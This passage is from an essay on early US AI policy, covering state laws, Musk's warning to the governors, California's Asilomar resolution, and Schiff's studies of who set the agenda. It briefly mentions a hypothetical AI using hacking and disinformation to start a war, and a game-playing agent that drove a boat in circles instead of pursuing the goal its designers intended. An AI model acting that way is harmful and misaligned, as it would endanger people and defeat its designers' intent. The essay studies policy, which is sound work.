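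Civil rights groups and AI safety advocates also needed laws to cover different companies. The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 would have applied to companies based on their revenue and how much consumer data they held, so it might not have covered a research laboratory that was training a dangerous model but had few customers. A law based on the computing power used in training would have covered that laboratory but not a mortgage lender.

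Openness caused another conflict. Civil rights groups wanted companies to reveal more about their systems, and the 2022 bill's public repository would have helped. But by 2018, OpenAI was telling Congress that some discoveries might be too powerful to share. A regulator could require a company to publish its error rates without publishing its code, but the two sides would still have disagreed about how much outsiders should see.

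Before 2023, civil rights groups and the AI safety field differed most over binding rules. Civil rights groups wanted Congress to halt some uses of AI immediately and let regulators punish companies. Open Philanthropy feared premature regulation, and MIRI and OpenAI had mainly asked for research. The 2022 bill's listed endorsers included EPIC, Consumer Reports and the racial justice group Color of Change, but none of the AI safety organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. OpenAI's requests in these years were closer to the Security Industry Association's than to the ACLU's.

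## State legislatures

Nevada wrote a definition of AI into law in 2011, seven years before Congress did. Over the next decade, states passed laws on AI in cars, hiring, insurance, policing and the courts, but did very little about the risk of losing control of AI. California's legislature made the most explicit official statement on that risk, in a nonbinding resolution.

### Nevada's definition of AI

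Nevada needed its definition for a law on driverless cars. The bill required the state's transportation department to authorise tests in certain areas and to let cars that met its standards onto the roads. Because the state Senate's exhibits included a newspaper article about Google's experimental cars, Calo (2011), in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, guessed that such coverage had prompted the bill.

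The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Artificial intelligence defined* (2011) defines AI as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Under this definition, a car park barrier that lifts when a car approaches might count as AI because an attendant used to do that job, while a program that designed drugs by a method no chemist would use might not. Calo found the bill's definition of an autonomous vehicle circular, and worried that it might require the state to test and certify a Lexus that could only park itself.

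Nevada soon removed AI from its definition of an autonomous vehicle, through a 2013 amendment reproduced in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *"Autonomous vehicle" defined* (2015). In the Nevada Revised Statutes (2024), the chapter on autonomous vehicles takes its terms from an engineering standard and no longer lists AI among its definitions. Congress's 2018 definition of AI has lasted longer, perhaps because little depended on its wording at first, whereas Nevada's officials had to decide which cars to test.

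Between 2017 and 2022, 47 states considered around 650 measures on driverless cars and passed about 60, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). For driverless cars, as in Congress, "safety" mostly meant whether a vehicle was fit for the road.

### Elon Musk and the governors

On 15 July 2017, Musk gave the country's governors a much more alarming account of AI. Brian Sandoval, Nevada's Republican governor, interviewed him at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Rhode Island. Sandoval had probably invited him for reasons other than AI, since in the association's *Nevada Governor Brian Sandoval Announces Elon Musk To Appear*, Sandoval talked about Tesla's battery factory in Nevada.

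Sandoval asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk answered that robots would do everything better than people and called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*.

*Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reports two arguments Musk made for regulating AI early. The first was that governments usually wait until a product has hurt people, which he thought would be too late with AI. The second was that a company could not slow down alone, because its shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster, so regulators would have to make all the companies pause together. As an example of the danger, he imagined an AI that used hacking and disinformation to start a war, raising the value of defence investments.

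The governors disagreed about how to respond. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said "you could have heard a pin drop", and that he had thought about this more than anything else at the meeting. He imagined an AI cutting off a city's electricity or water, and suggested that governors from both parties work on solutions together. Doug Ducey, an Arizona Republican who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, was surprised to hear Musk propose new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Connecticut Public's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports both reactions, along with an objection from Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI, who said that a desire to dominate does not come with intelligence. LeCun's point resembles Sherman's distinction between intelligence and ambition, but it does not really answer Musk's example,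 in which the AI needs only a badly chosen goal to be dangerous.

When Hickenlooper and Ducey pressed Musk for specifics, he said that government first needed to understand how fast the technology was moving. His answer was close to what OpenAI, which he co-chaired, was asking of Congress, but it did not include a proposal for a state law.

Musk also met several governors privately. According to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*, they discussed state rules on direct car sales to the public, which Louisiana had recently restricted. Tesla could name the car sales law it wanted changed, but Musk had won the governors' attention on AI without offering a proposal for them to adopt. The AI laws that Colorado passed in 2021 and 2022 dealt with insurance and facial recognition.

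### California and the Asilomar principles

In January 2017, AI researchers and others met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on 23 principles for developing AI. The Future of Life Institute led the work. On 5 April 2018, Kevin Kiley, a Republican in the California Assembly, introduced a resolution endorsing the principles. The Assembly passed it in June and the Senate on 30 August, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018).

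The resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reprints the whole list. Several of the principles go further than anything Congress had passed:

- **Race avoidance:** Teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.
- **Value alignment:** Designers should be able to assure that the goals of highly autonomous systems match human values.
- **Risks:** People must plan for the dangers of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact.
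- **Self-improvement:** Systems that can rapidly improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures".
- **Common good:** Developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

California's legislature named the list and copied it in full, which makes this the clearest case before 2023 of a legislature adopting the language of AI safety specialists. For most federal documents, the evidence of influence is a similar phrase or a shared topic. In the same month, Congress enacted a definition of AI from which drafters had removed AGI.

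In the resolution, the legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values and sends copies to Kiley. The resolution imposes no requirements, assigns no tasks to agencies and funds no programmes. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) acknowledges that the principles are not enforceable, but calls the vote a historic show of support.

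Kiley told Techwire that the legislature had considered AI only in narrow ways, and that he was using the resolution to start a dialogue and "put some of these issues on people's radar". After the vote, he said that endorsing the principles would help reinforce California's "competitive edge", an argument that did not depend on an interest in superintelligence.

The measure passed without opposition. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2018) counts 52 Democratic sponsors, 20 Republicans and one other. The four sessions listed in CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) add up to 62 minutes. This near-universal support is weak evidence that members feared losing control of AI, because the principles also cover privacy, shared prosperity and research funding. Even a member who thinks the expected impact of existential risk is zero can accept the principle on it, because a proportionate response would then require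 no action.

The Assembly endorsed the principles again in August 2023, by 74 votes to 0, in a resolution that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "virtually identical" to Kiley's. The last action listed in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) is the resolution's referral to a Senate committee. The principles described purposes that a law like California's 2024 testing bill might serve, but there is no evidence that the resolution led to that bill, which the governor vetoed.

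### Study bodies in Vermont, New York and Alabama

Other states set up groups to study AI. Brian Cina, a state representative from Burlington, led the creation of Vermont's task force, which began meeting in September 2018. VTDigger (2019) reports that he was concerned about people using AI for unjust purposes and about officials who did not understand it. These concerns were closer to AI ethics than to loss of control of AI.

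Vermont's task force had fourteen members from government, universities, industry and civil liberties groups. In early 2020 it recommended a permanent state commission on AI and a code of ethics, modelled on European Union guidelines, that would call for human oversight and transparency. It also recommended grants for small AI businesses and more AI education in schools. The members could not agree on a definition of AI, according to StateScoop's *Vermont calls for AI ‘code of ethics’*.

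Vermont's AI task force advised against regulating the technology itself. John Cohn, a member who worked at IBM, argued that rules on algorithms or companies' research could hold back innovation, and that the state should instead regulate particular uses, such as self-driving cars. Regulating uses makes sense for a biased hiring program, which harms nobody until an employer uses it, but works less well for loss of control, because a dangerous system might cause harm while its developers were still training or testing it. Vermont later created a division of AI inside its digital services agency.

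In 2019, New York's legislature created a commission to study "how to regulate artificial intelligence, robotics and automation" (New York State Senate, *An Act creating a temporary state commission*). Governor Andrew Cuomo told Newsday that it would report on how to "optimize use to benefit New Yorkers and our economy". There is little public record of any recommendations it made. In March 2024, a member of the Assembly introduced a bill to create a commission with the same name and task (New York State Assembly, *An Act creating a temporary state commission*, 2024).

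Alabama's AI commission focused mainly on growth. Jabo Waggoner, a Republican state senator, proposed it in 2019 with support from the head of the Birmingham Business Alliance, according to Yellowhammer News' *Waggoner helping Alabama lead on artificial intelligence growth*. Greg Canfield, the state's commerce secretary, chaired the 25-member commission. The Alabama Senate Republicans' *Greg Canfield and Jabo Waggoner to Lead Alabama's Artificial Intelligence Commission* says it was to recommend ways AI could benefit the state's economy. Business Alabama's *Alabama Experts Assembled to Exploit AI Prospects* describes five areas of study, all meant to show what government should do to support AI. The commission's report was due in May 2020, early in the pandemic. In 2021 the state established a Council on Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence.

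These bodies were typical of how states responded to AI. Jacobson and colleagues list 19 measures on AI that states enacted between 2019 and 2022, leaving out those on driverless cars and data privacy. None of the 19 dealt with loss of control over AI. Six regulated a use of AI, and the other 13 set up studies, built up the government's own expertise or encouraged the industry, in one case only by commending it.

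### A survey of state legislators

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, following up an email experiment by two of the three researchers. Only 129 offices replied, about 2 percent, but they came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all legislators. Nobody replied from California, which had endorsed the Asilomar principles, or from Nevada, which had defined AI a decade earlier.

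The two parties agreed on a good deal. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About 96 percent said AI should be carefully managed, though few politicians would disagree with that. The parties differed more on what form regulation should take and on uses of AI that already divided them.

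| Respondents who agreed | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in product, news and content recommendations | 53% | 48% |
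| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Most Republicans who did not want formal regulation preferred lighter government oversight, and only 8 percent wanted to leave companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building government expertise in AI, and they ranked private companies much higher as groups worth listening to. On ethical questions, though, members of both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups.

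The researchers also looked for the broad differences in outlook that best explained the answers of the 91 respondents who had answered all twelve relevant questions. The most important, which accounted for 54 percent of the variation, set innovation against ethics and regulation and had little to do with party. The second, which accounted for 21 percent, was tied to party.

These results are suggestive at best. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so chance alone could throw off a result near 50 percent for them by around 15 points. The large gap on policing is hard to explain by chance, but the survey could easily have missed a moderate disagreement about when to regulate.

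The survey also doesn't show how legislators saw loss of control, because no question covered it. The ten kinds of legislation it listed for them to support ranged from facial recognition to the supply of engineers, and none concerned highly capable systems. The question closest to AI safety mentioned self-driving cars malfunctioning or being hacked.

### Four cases in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

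Jacobson and colleagues then examined how five of the six regulatory laws passed, treating two Illinois laws as one case. They left out the sixth, an Alabama law on facial recognition, partly because they could not get enough of its records.

Some courts use software to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. In Idaho in 2019, Greg Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would have required proof that such software was free of bias. One opponent denied that the software was biased, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers said that the existing system of money bail was the real injustice. Chaney and his allies then emphasised transparency. They dropped the bias requirement and kept a rule that opened all documents about the software to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

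Jeff Clayton, one of the bill's main supporters, helped draft it and ran a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds. Those companies lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to make the software harder to use. A threatened industry with experienced lobbyists could therefore persuade Republicans to regulate AI.

**Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** The first law required employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. It passed with support from both parties, and two of the three witnesses who registered support in one House committee represented the Chamber of Commerce. Two years later, a second bill required employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state if they relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person. It had no enforcement provisions, but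 a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Mary Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notifying applicants might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI.

A 2021 Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms required companies to test their systems and report the results. Those who opposed it or asked for major changes included ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

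**Colorado, 2022.** The next year's bill was stricter in some ways, because it paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. It still won some Republican votes, including from members who had vocally opposed the insurance bill. All six academics who testified supported it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The police chiefs' association encouraged a pause until there were clear rules.

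#### Subsystem shopping

The second Colorado case illustrates what the researchers call subsystem shopping. A policy subsystem is an established field, such as criminal justice or education, with its own experts, interest groups and familiar arguments. AI had no subsystem of its own in these years, so a sponsor could attach a bill to whichever existing field was least contested.

If the Colorado bill had covered only the police, members might have treated it as another vote on crime, which usually splits the parties. Because it also covered schools, a Republican could see it partly as a measure about children and their data. The technology was the same, but the likely allies and objections were different. Framing a bill around a different issue is distinct from choosing a friendly committee or court, which political scientists call venue shopping, but the two can go together. For example,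 a member of Congress who presented an AI testing programme as defence research would be doing both.

The Colorado evidence doesn't settle whether this is why the bill won Republican votes. Academics supported the bill, the companies that opposed it were poorly organised, and the police were not united against it. Any of these could explain the difference from the insurance vote. Jacobson and colleagues do not quote a sponsor who gives party politics as the reason for including schools. In Idaho, they have better evidence that a sponsor tried to change the subject. Chaney talked about society's growing indifference to technology, and a civil liberties witness described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. The lawsuit interested members who had opposed the bill when it seemed to be about bail.

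### Why agreement came early and whether it lasted

Jacobson and colleagues think early state laws were often bipartisan because neither party had a settled position on AI. Sponsors could describe the problem vaguely, propose mild requirements such as notice or consent, and rely on academics whom both parties respected. AI developers had not yet built strong lobbying operations in the states.

The researchers argue that three changes then narrowed this opening: legislators tied AI to subjects that already divided the parties, especially racial discrimination; companies coordinated their lobbying better; and sponsors moved from notice and transparency to stronger requirements. The early agreement may also have been shallower than it looked. A Democrat might vote for a notice requirement as a first step towards regulation, and a Republican to prevent anything stronger.

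The Illinois and Colorado insurance cases fit this account, but the study examined only bills that became law. If party conflict killed many bills in committee, early state politics was more divided than these cases suggest. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers state AI laws more broadly. In the Niskanen Center's interview with Parinandi, *Making AI policy, are we falling behind or rushing in*, the host's summary of one finding is that party alignments help shape where AI consumer protection laws appear, which is consistent with the vote on insurance.

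The claim that bipartisanship has faded is less well supported for the states than for Washington. Much of the researchers' evidence from after 2022 concerns public opinion and the federal government. NPR Illinois reported in February 2026 that legislators in most states wanted to regulate AI and that Democrats and Republicans were working together to do it. David Primo, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, said that big technology companies had "scrambled the typical ideological alignments of the left and the right".

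## What studies show about who set the agenda

The political scientist Daniel Schiff has tried to measure which concerns shaped early American AI policy and whose concerns they were. His evidence comes from federal documents, Twitter messages and an experiment on state legislators, all from 2016 to 2021. Although he was not trying to measure AI safety specifically, some of his results bear on critics' claim, made since 2023, that a small network of funders and specialists set the agenda.

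### What federal officials wrote about

Schiff's study of 63 federal documents used a collection that the White House's National AI Initiative Office had posted as key strategic papers on AI. He read about 2,300 pages and tagged each relevant paragraph with the problems, solutions, events and issue frames he found in it. He weighted every document equally when calculating percentages, so that one long report on bias could not dominate the results.

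Nearly all the documents mentioned both innovation (59 of 63) and ethics (57), while 37 mentioned geopolitics. A passing mention takes an official very little effort, so Schiff also compared how often each frame came up within a document. Innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. No frame clearly led in the other seven.

Officials tended to discuss ethics in introductions and mission statements, and less in their recommendations. They also often valued ethics as a means to other goals. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, wrote that building public trust in AI could guard against "reputational impacts to the Department". The four most common solutions were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training. Together they made up 53 percent of the solutions Schiff counted.

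He found 274 references to focusing events, using a loose definition that could include a program's victory at Go. Nearly 96 percent were economic, military or technical. Only ten documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. The agencies rarely mentioned wrongful arrests or self-driving car crashes, even though House members were holding hearings on facial recognition in these years.

Warnings from famous people such as Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were "hardly present" either. This finding matters more for AI safety than the 96 percent figure does, because Schiff coded expert concerns as a traditional kind of event. An official who quoted Hawking on human extinction would therefore have raised that figure.

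Schiff dropped AGI from his list of problems because it came up so rarely. It had fewer than 63 mentions, an average of less than one per document, even though the collection included the federal research plan of October 2016, which had a paragraph on long-term safety. The sixteen problems he kept had 4,689 mentions combined.

"Safety" and "value alignment" were both on the list, but neither was prominent. Value alignment, bias, inequality, civil rights and vulnerable groups together received about 16 percent of the attention, an average of just over 3 percent each. The four most common problems (realising AI's benefits, the workforce, technical performance and security) together received 44 percent, so safety can't have received more than 11 percent. Even 11 percent would overstate official concern about losing control of AI, since safety in these papers also covered driverless cars.

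Schiff was the only coder, and he recoded a sample to check his own consistency. The sources are a bigger limitation for judging who set the agenda. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, and Schiff notes that he did not study hearings, lobbying or private meetings. The office that chose the documents also existed to carry out a law whose first stated purpose was American leadership in AI, so it may have favoured documents about leadership.

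### Whether the public led Congress

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined whether members of Congress paid more attention to AI when the public did, and whether this depended on how AI was framed. He collected 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019.

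Testing whether one group leads another takes several steps:

1. Count each group's messages about AI week by week.
2. Replace the counts with changes from one week to the next. Interest in AI was growing everywhere, and any two series that grow over three years will look related.
3. Allow for each group's own habits. A burst of messages from Congress one week affects what is normal for Congress the next, whatever the public does.
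4. See whether the public's changes help to explain what is left of the changes in Congress, then swap the two groups and try again.

Suppose the public posts 30,000, 34,000 and 31,000 messages in three successive weeks, and Congress posts 6, 9 and 7. The public's count rises by 4,000 and then falls by 3,000, while Congress's rises by 3 and then falls by 2. The counts rise and fall together, which suggests a connection, but they don't show which group moved first.

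In Schiff's main results, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in public messages was associated with about 1.5 extra messages from Congress in the same week. He puts this at 22 percent above the usual level of 6.7 a week, but his total of 1,477 messages averages about 9.4 a week, which would make the increase about 16 percent. When he swapped the groups, a similar rise in messages from Congress was associated with only 2.4 percent more from the public. *New York Times* coverage was associated with a 13 percent increase in messages from Congress.

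Schiff takes the gap between 22 and 2.4 percent as a sign that the public influenced Congress more than Congress influenced the public. I would expect a similar gap even if neither influenced the other.

Congress posted so little about AI that one or two extra messages were a large percentage increase, while the public's much larger total varied much less in proportion. The link was also about equally reliable in both directions, much as one would expect if the two groups simply moved together. The probability of seeing so strong a link by chance was 0.003 in one direction and 0.002 in the other.

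Earlier weeks are a better guide to who moved first, but the results are mixed. In the simpler models, public messages had no significant effect on Congress one to three weeks later. Schiff also modelled the public, Congress and the newspaper together, looking back two weeks. In that analysis, public messages accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in what Congress posted, while Congress accounted for almost none of the variation in what the public posted. This suggests that the public led, but the calculation usually has to assume which group led when both moved in the same week.

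Outside events also complicate the findings. If a company unveils a striking new system, the public and members of Congress may both post about it within days without either having influenced the other. Schiff himself cautions against reading the results as proof of cause.

The results also differed by frame. The link between the public and Congress was clear for messages about innovation (a 20 percent increase), uncertain for ethics (13 percent, which could well be chance) and close to zero for competition with other countries. Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress only on the economic side of AI. This is probably too strong for ethics, where the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Congress averaged about two ethics messages a week, and when Schiff checked 1,000 public messages by hand, he found that his keywords had missed 30 percent of those about ethics.

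Ethics grew from almost nothing in early 2017 to about half of Congress members' messages about AI by the end of 2019, while its share of public messages rose only from around 5 or 6 percent to 8. The timing suggests that the campaign over facial recognition, which included *Gender Shades*, the ACLU's test on members of Congress and the House hearings, may have contributed to the rise in Congress, but Schiff did not test this.

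The study also cannot isolate concern about losing control of AI. Words such as "safe", "threat" and "human control" counted towards ethics, so a warning about superintelligence fell into the same category as a complaint about biased hiring software. "Rise" counted towards innovation, so a message about the rise of killer robots could have been placed in that category. Schiff notes that a separate AI safety frame became more prominent in the 2020s.

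"The public" here means people who used the hashtag #AI, many of whom may have worked in technology or sold it. They are a poor stand-in for voters. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), which is not about AI, reports that state legislators respond to local constituents and national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. If members of Congress behave similarly, a few hundred committed activists could influence them more than millions of casual messages.

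The number of legislators paying attention was also small. Schiff found accounts for 639 members who served in these three years, and only 42 of them posted about AI ten times or more, so anyone who wanted to influence Congress on AI had few people to start with.

### What gets a legislator's attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran an experiment, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, so they could draw firmer conclusions about cause. Working with an AI think tank in late 2021, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages, so any sizeable difference in response probably came from the message. They also registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

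Each office received a message containing a story, expert information or, as a control, background on the think tank, and the message stressed either technological competition or ethics. One story was about rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match. In a later account of the experiment, Schiff and Schiff say they counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar, or attended the webinar.

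Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control message, and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative gains, so their practical size depends on how many offices respond to the control message. The table applies both gains to three assumed response rates.

| Offices per 1,000 engaging after the control message (assumed) | After expert information | After a story |
|---|---|---|
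| 20 | about 26 | about 27 |
| 50 | 64 | 67 |
| 100 | 128 | 134 |

If 50 offices in every thousand had engaged anyway, a story would have led 17 more to engage. Stories and expert information would have differed by only three offices per thousand, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic frames also did equally well among legislators of both parties.

This result suggests that politicians will listen to worries about technology even if no one mentions China. But the experiment did not include a message about losing control of AI, and its ethics story was about a real man who had already been arrested. In 2021, someone worried about AGI would have had to offer a hypothetical disaster or a small laboratory failure, such as the video-game boat that OpenAI's system drove in circles, and legislators might have found either less compelling.

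Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond, as were offices in well-staffed legislatures. The legislatures with the least expertise of their own may therefore be the hardest for outside groups to reach.

Clicks are also weak evidence of an effect on legislation. Adam Zelizer, who studies how legislators make decisions, told the Niskanen Center about an experiment that measured something closer to lawmaking. Working for a caucus in an unnamed southern state, he briefed about 75 legislators on real bills, choosing at random who heard about which. He could then test whether the information changed their positions on those bills. A similar experiment on AI safety bills would be much more informative than a count of clicks, but there were hardly any such bills before 2023.

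Schiff and Schiff showed that an organisation can get some legislators' attention by emailing them a good story. An experiment can't establish whether particular organisations did this on AI safety, or whether it made any difference, because those are historical questions.

### How to judge a claim of influence

Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a doctoral dissertation that drew on all three lines of research, concluded that the emerging agenda remained "primarily expert-driven". This does not by itself support the claim about a small network, because "experts" could be people who wanted different things, such as a standards engineer at NIST, a Google executive and a MIRI researcher. In the federal documents, proposals to involve experts mostly referred to people from industry and government.

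The counts of frames seem to be evidence against the view that the network set the agenda. If people who feared AGI had set it, officials would probably have mentioned AGI more than once per document. A critic could reply that the network hid its purpose by presenting its proposals as ways to compete with China. This could be true in particular cases, but it is weak as a general argument because both the presence and the absence of safety language would then count as evidence of the network's influence. Examining particular decisions would avoid this problem.

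A convincing case that a group influenced a decision needs a proposal that came before the decision and some sign of contact, such as a citation, a request for advice or a job. The proposal should also be distinctive. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a group influenced a clause in a bill. If it did, there is perhaps a 90 percent chance that the clause resembles the group's proposal. If it didn't, but dozens of others wanted the same thing, the chance of a resemblance might still be 60 percent. Seeing the resemblance should then raise the observer's estimate to only 60 percent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). If hardly anybody else had proposed it, and the chance of an accidental resemblance was 5 percent, the estimate should rise to about 95 percent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05)).

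The numbers are invented, but real cases differ in this way. Many groups wanted NIST to do more on AI, so the fact that OpenAI wanted something similar is weak evidence of its influence. The 2016 research plan called for values that provably survive when a system modifies itself. Very few people outside MIRI's circle were asking the government for that, so the plan's resemblance to MIRI's ideas is much stronger evidence.

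Finally, it is usually hardest to establish what officials would have done otherwise, and the evidence for most of the better-documented steps does not establish it.

| Step | Link on record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Clause on superhuman AI, 2003 | Press reports credit Brad Sherman with the amendment | Who chose the final wording |
| White House report and research plan, 2016 | Both cite papers by AI safety specialists | Whether the papers changed any recommendation |
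| California resolution, 2018 | It names and reprints the Asilomar principles | Whether members cared about the principles on catastrophic risk |
| NIST's role in the National AI Initiative Act, 2021 | OpenAI's witnesses had asked Congress for measurement | Whether they influenced sponsors who already favoured NIST |
| Chip subsidies, 2021 | CSET says congressional offices asked for its recommendations | Which clauses, if any, CSET changed |
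| NSCAI's proposal on encounters between autonomous systems, 2021 | The commission cites Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz | Whether it would have made the proposal anyway |
| Chip export controls, 2022 | Ben Buchanan moved from CSET to the White House and worked on them | Whether concern about AI safety affected the rules |

The people in this table do not form one network. Sherman acted in 2003 without an organised group behind him. The White House finished its 2016 documents before Open Philanthropy made most of its large grants for AI policy, including those to OpenAI and CSET. The later steps are more connected to Open Philanthropy's money, through CSET, CNAS and OpenAI. But as in the dispute over conflicts of interest, the money alone does not show that the funder asked for a particular clause.

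The measures whose origins are easiest to trace also tend to be the least forceful. California's resolution copied the specialists' text in full but required nothing. The export controls had large consequences, but their link to AI safety is much less certain. This pattern may partly reflect gaps in the records, since legislators have little reason to hide the source of a symbolic resolution and more reason to be discreet about the source of a rule that costs companies money.

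The laws that did pass also don't clearly show who set the agenda, because AI safety organisations and technology companies had mostly asked for the same things. A law requiring companies to test their most capable models would have been better evidence of the safety organisations' influence, because most companies had reason to resist it. Congress passed no such law in this period, but few safety organisations had asked for one, so its absence isn't strong evidence that they lacked influence.

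### What the records leave out

Newer research covers hearings, bills and votes, which Schiff's studies mostly did not. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings on AI oversight and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. OpenAI's presence at all four hearings between 2016 and 2019 described earlier looks like an early version of the same pattern. But a witness list doesn't show who suggested the witnesses or whether anyone changed their mind.

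*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) includes a scan of 82,967 bills from the Congresses since 2015. Of these, 558 (about 0.7 percent) had titles about AI, and 14 of those became law. The Congressional Research Service's higher count includes provisions in spending and defence bills, which a search of titles can easily miss. These provisions include most of the federal AI law that mattered for safety before 2023.

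Votes have a similar weakness. Chinnu Parinandi told the Niskanen Center that his team had identified 181 state bills on AI up to 2022 and then looked for roll calls on them. A roll call can show which legislators supported a bill and whether party or ideology predicts their support. But a bill that never reaches a vote leaves no roll call, and preventing a vote on a proposal is among the most effective things an interest group can do.

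Private conversations are harder still to study, though one example from after this period has become public. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a Signal chat in which Democratic legislators from different states compare what lobbyists are telling them. New York Assembly member Alex Bores and his co-sponsor removed a section on outside audits from the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, because they thought it had become too weak. They decided to save it for another bill, partly because others in the chat feared that a weak version would limit how strict later laws could be.

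A researcher comparing the finished act with outside groups' proposals would find no sign of that advice, because it led to a section being cut. Drafts might show that the section was removed, but not why. Outsiders know the reason only because Bores told a reporter, and few of the aides who drafted AI bills between 2016 and 2022 have given a similar account.
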